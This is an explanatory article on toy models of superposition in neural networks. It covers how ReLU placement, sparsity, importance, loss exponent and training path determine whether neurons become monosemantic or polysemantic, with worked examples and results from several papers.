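# Monosemantic and Polysemantic Neurons in Toy Models of Superposition

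## The toy model and why a ReLU makes its neurons readable

An artificial neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works often start by collecting the inputs that give a single neuron a high value and looking for what those inputs have in common. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one property of the input and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In 2022 a group at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard trained very small networks on artificial data, and some of those networks contained both kinds of neuron. Because the researchers had made the data themselves, they could check exactly what each neuron responded to.

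The puzzle behind the experiment appears in an earlier paper, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of the network's neurons detect curves. When an image that excites one of these neurons is slowly rotated, that neuron stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts. Another neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers optimised to excite it contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it is responding to these separate features rather than to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Neurons like this make a network much harder to understand, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

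Olah and colleagues also guessed at the cause. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, which responds to wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no such detector and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs do not appear together, a later layer can still recover which of the two was present, and the network needs one fewer neuron. They named this superposition. The idea is hard to test in InceptionV1 because nobody has a full list of the properties the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore built networks for which such a list exists.

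### The data and the loss

The input is a vector x of n numbers. Each number xᵢ is a feature, which stands for a property that a real network might represent, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a particular famous person in a text. One can think of x as the activations of an imagined larger network that has a neuron for every feature. In this view, the experiment tests how much of that larger network a smaller one can represent.

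Each feature is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. S is called the sparsity, and the 'density' p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. With 20 features and S = 0.9, an input has two active features on average. The zeros reflect the fact that most properties are absent most of the time. Most patches of a photograph, for example, contain no dog's head. In most of the experiments, all features have the same sparsity. Elhage and colleagues note in a footnote that the choice of a uniform distribution is arbitrary.

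The network has to reproduce x after squeezing it through a hidden layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Its training loss is a weighted squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where x′ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of feature i and Iᵢ is the feature's importance. Importance represents the fact that some properties matter more to a task than others; a floppy-ear detector is worth a lot to a network that must tell dog breeds apart. In one experiment with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, Iᵢ = 0.7ⁱ, so each feature's error counts for 70 per cent as much as that of the feature before it, and the last feature counts for about a thousandth of the first.

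### Two features in one dimension

The simpler of the two reconstruction models has a ReLU at its output and nowhere else. A ReLU is the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The model is

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is an m × n matrix whose column Wᵢ is the direction in the hidden layer along which the model stores feature i. The model reads the features back out with the transpose of W, so it is unambiguous which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b lets the model output a constant for a feature it does not store; the best constant is the feature's average value, here p/2. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses the model as a test bed, with equal importance for every feature.

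Putting the two lines together gives, for each output,

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference, the error that other active features cause when their directions overlap with Wᵢ. If all the stored directions are at right angles, every product Wᵢ·Wⱼ is zero and there is no interference, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions. Superposition means representing more features than the layer has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Without the output ReLU, the model never does this and stores only the m most important features, much as principal component analysis would.

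The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden layer holds one number, h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Two features that share a dimension in opposite directions form an antipodal pair.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden value h | Output (x′₁, x′₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) |
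| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The model reconstructs the pair perfectly whenever at most one of the features is active, because any interference is then negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. When both are active, the smaller one vanishes and the larger one shrinks, and if they are equal they cancel completely. Both are active with probability p², which is one input in a hundred when the density p is 0.1.

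All of this depends on the ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same pair for features that are either on or off. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance at density p. That is about 95 per cent at a density of 0.05, and it approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

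### Rotating the hidden layer

It is tempting to look at a single hidden unit of this model and ask which features it responds to. The answer would mean nothing. Take any orthogonal matrix O, that is, a rotation or reflection of the hidden space, and replace W with OW. The output depends on W only through the product WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

because OᵀO is the identity. Every output stays the same, and so does the loss, while the numbers in the individual hidden units can change completely.

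Suppose a model with two hidden units stores feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1), so that each unit carries one feature. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees moves feature 1 to (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 to (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now vary with both features, so anyone who examined them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating the layer back restores the original arrangement.

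So a unit can be polysemantic when nothing is in superposition. Shi and colleagues use this example to justify defining superposition by the overlap between feature directions, plus the requirement that some decoder can recover the features. Rotation doesn't change this overlap, whereas what a single unit responds to depends on the choice of axes. Superposition does imply polysemanticity, at least in a layer that has neurons, because if the layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one of them.

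Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for layers with a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. Word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words, have no such axes. Neither does the hidden layer of the output-ReLU model, so the researchers inspect WᵀW in this model rather than W.

The rotation argument is about what a network computes, and training might still favour some axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found this in a language model with 200 million parameters. The residual stream is the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and write to. After a small change to the model's normalisation step, they could rotate this vector at random with little effect on the loss. Before the rotation, though, a few coordinates had far larger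 values than the rest, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They suspect the cause is Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each parameter separately. A follow-up post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, gradient descent gives the same network as it would have without the rotation, whereas Adam gives a different one. Training could presumably favour some axes in a toy model too, though the model's outputs would not depend on them.

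### What a hidden ReLU changes

The other reconstruction model, the hidden-ReLU model, has one more operation:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The data and the loss are the same as before, but a ReLU acts on each axis separately, so it matters how the features line up with the axes. In the two-feature example, when each feature has its own axis, the input (0, 1) gives the hidden values (0, 1), and the model reproduces it exactly. After the 45-degree rotation, the same input gives (−0.71, 0.71), the ReLU cuts this to (0, 0.71), and the readout is (0.5, 0.5). No readout could recover both inputs, because the input (0.5, 0.5) also produces the hidden values (0, 0.71).

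*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the changes of axes that a ReLU allows. These are the invertible linear maps that, applied before the ReLU, have the same effect as some invertible linear map applied after it. The only ones are reordering the neurons, multiplying each neuron by a positive number, and combinations of the two. Multiplication doesn't work in the toy model, because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are the same numbers, so doubling them would quadruple its contribution to the output. That leaves reordering, which only changes the neurons' labels. Smooth alternatives such as GELU, a common choice in language models, are also restrictive. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that no rescaling before these functions is equivalent to a rescaling after them.

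There is some evidence that the ReLU also matters in real networks. Godfrey and colleagues gradually rotated one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, away from its axes and counted how many units matched a human-labelled concept. The count fell when the layer had a ReLU at its output. It did not fall in a version they trained without that ReLU, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer classifier that also lacks an activation function at that point. The comparison is imperfect because the networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation.

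Elhage and colleagues left the bias out of the toy model's hidden layer because, when they allowed one, training made all the hidden biases positive. This lifted every neuron above zero, where a ReLU passes numbers through unchanged, so the layer became linear again. Given enough features, the network makes the layer linear even without a bias, because the average of many features can serve as one. The underlying weakness is that copying an input does not require a hidden ReLU, which only gets in the way. This is partly why they kept the model to ten features and five neurons.

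### Reading W one neuron at a time

When the hidden neurons have a ReLU, the weight matrix W can be read directly. Row k lists the weights from every feature to neuron k. If only feature i is active, with value 1, neuron k outputs Wₖᵢ, or zero if that entry is negative. A neuron is monosemantic if its row has one nonzero entry and polysemantic if it has several. Elhage and colleagues draw each row as a stack of coloured bars, one colour per feature, which makes polysemantic neurons easy to spot.

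A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons. It does not guarantee that they will. Superposition is one thing that can prevent it, but the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several others that apply even when a layer has neurons to spare. Training may settle on a messy solution whose loss is low but not the lowest possible, and sparse features make this more likely: two rare features that share a neuron seldom collide, so there is little pressure to separate them. Features that tend to occur together may end up on one neuron as a blend. And some computations call for mixtures. A small ReLU network can multiply x by y using the identity

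xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and its neurons then respond to sums and differences of x and y, although there are only two features and nothing is in superposition. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add noise during training to the list, since it can push a network to store a feature redundantly across several neurons.

According to the post, superposition probably accounts for a substantial part of the polysemantic neurons found in practice. This seems reasonable, but the post offers no measurement. For large language models, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis and points out that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. Superposition is easier to establish in the toy model, because one can count the features that W represents and compare that number with m.

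The hidden ReLU also rules out the antipodal pair. If two features share a single neuron with weights 1 and −1, the neuron's value is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). When only feature 2 is active, the neuron stays at zero, as it does for an empty input, and the feature is lost. Making both weights positive does not help, because a given value could then come from either feature. Two features that share a neuron need at least one more neuron to tell them apart.

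## How neurons come to share features as sparsity rises

Elhage and colleagues trained the hidden-ReLU model with ten features and five neurons. Importance followed 0.75ⁱ, so an error on the last feature counted about 7.5 per cent as much as the same error on the first. All ten features had the same density, which the researchers varied. Networks this small were hard to train well, so they trained 1,000 at each density and showed the one with the lowest loss. A single training run may not find a solution this good, although typical runs often found similar ones.

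### Six arrangements of five neurons

At densities above about 0.5, each neuron represents one feature, and the model does not represent the other five. As the density falls, neurons begin to share features.

| Density p | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features in the shared neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above about 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
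| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The same five neurons end up representing twice as many features, but the count doesn't rise at every step. It stays at seven as density falls from 0.15 to 0.12. In that step, one more neuron loses its exclusive feature, and the shared neurons represent slightly fewer features each on average, with six features across four neurons instead of five across three.

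As sparsity rises, features are less often active at the same time, so sharing a neuron causes less error. With ten features, about 99 per cent of inputs contain at least two active features at a density of 0.5, but only about 6 per cent do at 0.04. At densities from 0.2 to 0.5, the three most important features still have their own neurons, because errors on them add the most to the loss, while the next three share neurons.

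The best weights keep the same configuration over some ranges of density, then switch to a different one. From the plots, Elhage and colleagues thought this looked like a phase change, similar to the abrupt switches they had seen in how the output-ReLU model stores individual features. They did not find a way to formalise this idea for neurons.

### How shared neurons tell features apart

With a ReLU, an antipodal pair needs two neurons rather than one, and those two neurons also have room for a third feature. If each neuron is either on or off, there are four patterns, and the one with both off has to represent an empty input. The other three, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), each represent a feature, and the model uses this code at densities between 0.2 and 0.5. The feature with the pattern (1, 1) is at right angles to the other two, which form the antipodal pair.

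Weights of (1, −1) for feature A, (−1, 1) for feature B and (1, 1) for feature C have this geometry. They are idealised, and the trained values will differ, but with a bias of −1 on the output for C they show how the code works:

| Active features, each with value 1 | Before the hidden ReLU | Hidden values | Output (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
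| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| A and C | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |

The model correctly reconstructs any single feature at full strength. A and B cancel when they occur together, just as they would in one dimension, and A's output is twice as large as it should be when C is also active. The bias prevents A alone from activating the output for C, but it also means that the model reconstructs C at value x as ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero until x passes one half. Even so, the average squared error on C when it is the only active feature is 1/12, compared with 1/3 if the model always output zero for it.

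The code at a density of 0.15, with five features in three neurons, has no very simple explanation. The code at 0.12 is easier to explain, because one of its four shared neurons seems to separate important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature uses two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one. There are three ways to pick two neurons out of three and three ways to pick one, which makes six features. Between 0.05 and 0.08, the same scheme covers all five neurons. One neuron separates the two kinds of feature, and each feature uses either three of the other four neurons or just one, which gives four features of each kind.

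At 0.04 and below, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so the ten features use every pair. Each neuron belongs to four pairs, so it responds to four features. Each pair shares a neuron with six of the other nine, so an active feature always looks a little like six others. Elhage and colleagues presume that with more features the neurons would eventually settle into a denser binary code. Five neurons have 31 patterns other than all-off, so the last row of the first table probably reflects the choice of ten features more than any limit on five neurons.

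Marius Hobbhahn repeated the experiment and described it in *More findings on memorization and double descent*. He found five monosemantic neurons at zero sparsity and increasingly polysemantic ones as sparsity rose, and he describes his results as basically the same as the originals. The other replications that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper mostly concern the model without a hidden ReLU.

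### A task that needs the hidden ReLU

A serious objection to this experiment is that copying an input does not require a hidden ReLU, so the codes may only work around an obstacle that serves no purpose. Elhage and colleagues therefore built a second model that must output the absolute value of every feature, which it cannot do without the hidden ReLU.

Active features now take values between −1 and 1, and the model no longer uses the same weights for reading in and reading out:

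h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron passes on the positive values, and the other flips the sign of the negative ones. With three features and six neurons, training produces this solution. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output, so the researchers rescaled every neuron to make its largest input weight 1 before plotting it.

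The main experiment has 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to give 20 features two neurons each. Importance falls as 0.8ⁱ, so the 21st feature is about 1 per cent as important as the first, and the hundredth is less than a billionth as important.

At densities of 1.0 and 0.3, every neuron represents a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appear at 0.1. At 0.03, a small number are highly polysemantic, and these represent features of low importance. More neurons are highly polysemantic at 0.01, and they become more polysemantic at 0.003. At 0.001, when about nine in ten inputs have no active features, all 40 neurons are highly polysemantic.

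This answers the objection, at least for the general pattern, because neurons also shift from representing one feature to many when the ReLU is useful for the task. The shift starts at a much lower density than in the five-neuron model, but the thresholds aren't comparable because the two experiments differ in task, width and importance curve.

In the middle of the range, for instance at 0.01, a single network contains both pure neurons and very mixed ones. The loss assigns importance only to features, yet the neurons that represent the most important features tend to be the pure ones.

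Many neurons have a large weight for one feature, which Elhage and colleagues call the primary feature, and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. If a neuron has input weights of 1 and 0.2, the primary feature can drive it up to 1, but the secondary feature alone can't drive it above 0.2. Someone who collects the inputs that activate the neuron most will see the primary feature nearly every time and may well conclude that the neuron is monosemantic. The mix of features is visible only at lower activations, a pattern researchers had already described in language models.

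This account is less precise than that of the five-neuron model. The researchers judged how polysemantic each neuron was by eye, from plots of the weights. They also could not use the loss to measure how much extra computation is possible when features share neurons. As they note, making the features sparser changes the task, so the losses of networks trained at different densities are not comparable.

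### Sharing a neuron unequally

To find out how one neuron can help compute two absolute values without spoiling both, Elhage and colleagues examined a network with only a little superposition. Most of its weights computed absolute values in the plain way, but in two places a pair of neurons used a strategy the researchers named asymmetric superposition.

In the symmetric version, a neuron with input weights [1, −1] and output weights [1, 1] handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 1, and it adds 1 to both outputs. This is correct for the first output but gives the second an error as large as a full signal. When x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the second output is correct and the first has the error.

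The asymmetric version has input weights [2, −½] and output weights [½, 2]. The neuron computes h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Added to the first output | Added to the second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, −1) | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

Each feature still gets the correct value of 1 on its own output, but the interference is now 4 in one direction and ¼ in the other. More generally, input weights [a, −1/a] and output weights [1/a, a] give interference of a² and 1/a². The product of the two is always 1, so reducing the interference on one output increases it on the other.

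An error of 4 would add a lot to the loss, so the second neuron of the pair strongly inhibits the second output whenever x₁ would interfere with it. Suppose it subtracts 5x₁ (a number chosen for illustration). An input of (1, 0) then leaves the second output at 4 − 5 = −1, and the output ReLU turns this negative error into the correct answer, zero. The method fails when both features are active, which seldom happens when features are sparse. For example, an input of (1, −1) gives h = 2.5, so the first output is 1.25 and the second is 5 − 5 = 0, when both should be 1. The pattern leaves a few of the network's weights unexplained, and the researchers believe these act as small conditional biases.

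### What squared error favours

If 40 neurons can approximate the absolute values of more than 20 features, then a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons for. Researchers call this computation in superposition. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a related network with 50 hidden neurons that must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with values between −1 and 1. In 2026, researchers argued over whether that network performs computation in superposition.

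The obvious way to do this with 50 neurons is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring a feature costs an average squared error of

½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx = 1/6

over the range from −1 to 1 when the feature is active. Since this applies to half the features, the average is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network did better than that, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

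Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network placed its 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried the input past the neurons and added it to the output. Random directions are only nearly at right angles, so each feature came back with traces of the others. The neurons had to correct for these traces, which makes their real target

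y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the 'mixing matrix' M contains the corrections. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. When the researchers took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss went straight back to that level. The advantage also grew with the size of M, up to a point. The better loss evidently depended on the linear term Mx, and so it is no evidence of extra ReLUs.

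Shi and colleagues caution that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the mechanism is not yet fully understood. I expect the main conclusion to hold, because removing the mixing and adding it back in different amounts both support it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the senior author of that paper, then looked for a version in which features do share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), they removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and used a density of 0.02, so that two features are active on average. Under squared error, the network again learned half the features perfectly and ignored the others. When they trained it on the mean fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 features about equally well.

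Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. One output that is wrong by 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, the same total as 25 outputs that are each wrong by 0.1. With fourth powers, the single large error adds 0.0625 to the loss and the 25 small ones add 0.0025 together, so spreading the error makes the loss 25 times smaller.

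To measure how evenly a network treats its features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the per-feature errors by their mean. A network that gets half its features exactly right and misses the rest by the same amount scores 1. The squared-error networks scored 0.999. Every higher loss exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a score between 0.028 and 0.046, and the scores barely varied across ten random seeds.

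The squared-error network is entirely monosemantic, because to compute 50 separate ReLUs exactly it needs 50 neurons, one for each. In the fourth-power network, each feature uses five to seven neurons and each neuron helps compute ten to twelve features, so no neuron is monosemantic. The width, the features and the density are the same in both cases.

In the fourth-power network, which neurons are on determines which feature the network outputs, much as in the five-neuron model. To test this, the researchers moved the neuron values that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length. The second feature's output was then always the largest. The exact assignment of neurons to features hardly matters. A hand-designed code with small overlaps, plus three fitted numbers for the weights, came within 12 per cent of the trained network's loss, while ignoring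 half the features gives a loss about 28 times as high. Sharing neurons does make the outputs less accurate, since they rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The lower slope limits how much an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found a similar effect of the loss in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons and measured the interference that remains under the best linear readout. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum for a network of that shape. With fourth powers, it was within 0.02 per cent of the minimum, but random directions come just as close, so this result is not evidence that training found a special arrangement. The squared-error result does show that those networks ended up with features that a linear readout can barely separate.

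But the absolute-value model was also trained on squared error, and its neurons did come to share features. Unlike the 2026 network, it has unequal importances, an output bias and an output ReLU. The output ReLU may matter most, because it removes negative interference, which the 2026 network's purely linear output cannot do. Nobody has yet isolated the cause, and Shi and colleagues conclude only that researchers need to study the task, the architecture and the loss together.

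## What decides which features get a neuron of their own

The case of two features competing for one dimension is small enough to solve by hand. The model here is the output-ReLU model, which has no hidden ReLU, without biases. The first feature has importance 1 and density p₁, and the second has importance I and density p₂. The model can use the whole dimension for the first feature and leave out the second, or store both as an antipodal pair.

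### Two features in one dimension

A model that ignores the second feature outputs zero for it, so the squared error is x₂² whenever the feature is active. This averages 1/3 for values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ignoring the feature adds I·p₂/3 to the average loss.

The antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, and each error then equals the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform draws has a mean square of 1/6, and the pair therefore costs (1 + I)·p₁p₂/6. Sharing is cheaper when

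p₁ < 2I / (1 + I)

which is 0.67 for I = 0.5 and 0.18 for I = 0.1.

The second feature's density does not affect whether storing it alongside the first reduces error. If the second feature is rare, ignoring it adds little error, but storing it also adds little because the two features are seldom active together, and these effects cancel. The first feature's density does matter, because an unimportant second feature can share a neuron with the first unless the first is nearly always active.

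The exact density limit depends on how feature values are distributed and on whether the model has biases. Shi and colleagues make the same comparison for equally important features that are either on or off, where sharing is better only below a density of one half. With uniform values, sharing is better at any density below 1, because a collision usually leaves part of the larger feature intact. *Emergent phases of superposition* gives a formula in which biases reduce the loss from ignoring the second feature to I·(p₂/3 − p₂²/4). For I = 0.5 and equal densities, this lowers the limit for a sharing pair without biases from 0.67 to 0.44. But the loss from ignoring a feature shrinks roughly in proportion to density, while the loss from sharing shrinks with the square of density, so sharing is always better once the features are sparse enough.

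Elhage and colleagues drew this competition as a phase diagram. They varied the features' shared density from 1 down to 0.01 and the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. At each point they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. For comparison, they calculated which of three candidate solutions had the lowest loss: [1, 0], [0, 1] or the antipodal [1, −1]. The trained and calculated diagrams both had a region for each solution. By the calculation above, the antipodal region is widest at equal importance and narrows on both sides, because the model might drop whichever feature is less important.

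Toy Models of Superposition calls the boundaries first-order phase changes because the losses of two different solutions cross there. In the calculation without biases, the lowest loss is continuous at the crossing, but its slope halves as density rises past that point.

With three features and two dimensions, one feature can have a dimension to itself while the other two share. If all features have the same density p, pairing two of them adds a loss equal to the sum of their importances times p²/6, so the loss is lowest when the two least important features share. When densities differ, the added loss is (Iᵢ + Iⱼ)pᵢpⱼ/6, so pairing frequent features also increases the loss. Similarly, *Emergent phases of superposition* reports that a much larger network, with 10,000 equally important features that fire at unequal rates, represents the frequent ones first and gives them more of the available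 dimensions.

In a comment published with the paper of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the expected loss of the two-feature model without biases for every choice of weights. He found a solution that the researchers had not considered for the case where the features are dense and both important. In it, both weights are about 0.71 and have the same sign, so the model outputs half the sum of the two features for each of them. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime. With equal importances and both features always active, this solution has a loss of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for each of the three candidates. It has a lower loss than [1, −1] at densities above 4/7, or about 0.57.

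McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes shift gradually from one arrangement to another as sparsity changes. This explains a blurry patch in the trained diagram where the three regions meet, and means the sharp boundaries come partly from comparing only three fixed solutions. For some settings the loss has two minima, and the better one can be harder for training to reach.

### Capacity as a budget

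With many features it is no longer practical to compare arrangements one by one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of dividing up a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, each member of an antipodal pair of equal lengths has ½, and an ignored feature has 0. The capacities in a layer with D dimensions can add up to at most D.

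If extra capacity never makes the loss worse, and every division of the capacity budget has a weight matrix that produces it, the best division gives each unit of capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss most. A little more capacity must then reduce the loss equally for all features that share dimensions, or moving capacity between them would lower the loss. The reduction would be smaller for an ignored feature and may be larger for one that already has a full dimension, which is the most a feature can have.

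Sharing a dimension also requires diminishing returns: the first half of the dimension must help a feature more than the second half. If returns increase, it is better to give one feature the whole dimension and ignore the other than to give each feature half.

To get actual numbers, Scherlis and colleagues use a model with squares in place of ReLUs. The target is a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², and the network adds up the squares of D neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the features. The coefficient vᵢ serves as the feature's importance, although it isn't quite the same thing as I. The penalty for ignoring a feature grows with vᵢ², so a feature with vᵢ = 4 matters sixteen times as much to the loss as one with vᵢ = 1. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

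L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error in the coefficients of the squares. The second is interference, here the products xᵢxⱼ that the target does not contain. k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average second power. As k rises, accurate coefficients matter more relative to avoiding interference, so sharing neurons becomes more attractive.

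Sparse features have high kurtosis because their variance comes from a few large values. If a feature is active with probability p and zero otherwise, its active values must have a variance of 1/p to keep the overall variance at 1. The average fourth power of the active values then grows as 1/p². Including the zeros multiplies that average by p, so the kurtosis grows as 1/p. For active values distributed uniformly around zero, the kurtosis is k = 9/(5p).

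When k is above 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution, the best capacity is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1, with λ chosen so that the capacities add up to D. This puts features into three bands:

- A feature gets a dimension of its own if vᵢ is at least λ.
- The network ignores it if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(k − 1).
- Between those values it gets part of a dimension.

The sharing band spans a factor of (k − 1)/2 in importance, where k is the features' kurtosis. Sparser features have higher kurtosis, so the band widens as features become sparser. When k is 3 or less, the band disappears and the D most important features each get their own dimension.

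Take two dimensions and four features with importances 4, 1, 1 and 0.1:

| Importance vᵢ | Capacity at k = 9 (density 0.2) | Capacity at k = 101 (density about 0.018) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.485 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 |

At k = 9, λ is 1.6, so the first feature is well above the limit for a full dimension, and the last is below the limit of 0.4 for receiving any capacity. The last feature starts to receive capacity when k passes 39, at a density of about 0.046, and this capacity comes from the two middle features. The first feature keeps its full dimension however sparse the data become, because λ never rises above 2.1 in this example.

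The ReLU models do not fully follow this pattern. Scherlis and colleagues trained both their own model and Anthropic's ReLU model with six features in three dimensions. In Anthropic's model, but not in theirs, features could share even when one was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Capacity also tended to stay near ½ in Anthropic's model, presumably because of antipodal pairs, but changed smoothly in theirs. The budget argument explains why there are three bands, but where their edges fall depends on the model.

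The capacity results are about dimensions rather than neurons. Squaring each neuron separately doesn't create a privileged basis, because rotating the layer changes neither the sum of the squares nor any feature's capacity. A feature with its own dimension gets its own neuron only if something aligns the features with the neuron axes, such as a hidden ReLU whose neurons feed separate outputs.

### The same loss with different neurons

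Even with a privileged basis, importance and sparsity do not always determine how many neurons are monosemantic. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes a network whose data had 512 equally frequent and equally important features, of which eight were active on average. A fixed random matrix compressed these features into 64 input dimensions, and a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to help recover all 512. The input therefore had too few dimensions to give each feature its own, but the hidden layer had more than enough neurons to do so.

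Each feature was activated alone at full strength, and a neuron counted as monosemantic if its largest response, divided by the sum of its responses to all features, was above 0.999.

Models trained with different learning rates reached nearly the same loss, but high learning rates produced far more monosemantic neurons than low ones. In the run with the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The remaining four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons in the layer fired for most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what those neurons were computing. They lean towards thinking that the two kinds of solution are separate minima, because otherwise they would expect the neurons to change more after the loss had levelled off.

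The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had positive biases. A negative bias is useful because it keeps a neuron from firing on weak signals, which probably come from other features, since the 512 features overlap in the input. In one model, the neuron for a typical feature stayed silent until the feature's value reached about 0.4. When features were a quarter as frequent, this threshold fell to about 0.3. For the few features with two neurons, the second neuron bent the response again, which made the output more accurate at high values.

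Jermyn and colleagues then started training with all the biases near −1. At first no neuron could fire, so there was no gradient, and they added a small decay that slowly moved the biases towards zero until some neurons became active. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it could not affect which solutions were minima. Every learning rate they tried now gave a highly monosemantic model with a comparable loss. The data, architecture and final loss function were unchanged, so the difference came from the path that training took.

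Some polysemantic neurons remained. Each of these models had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, one more than the number of input dimensions. With 32 input dimensions there were 33, and with 128 there were 130. Together these neurons pass on an almost linear copy of the input and raise each output slightly in proportion to its feature. This compensates for the monosemantic neurons, which output zero at low values, where the best guess is small but not zero. A linear copy of a 64-dimensional input needs only about 64 neurons, so more would not help, though the researchers do not know why there is always a small excess. The neurons are polysemantic because the copy involves every feature at once, and a wider layer would still contain them.

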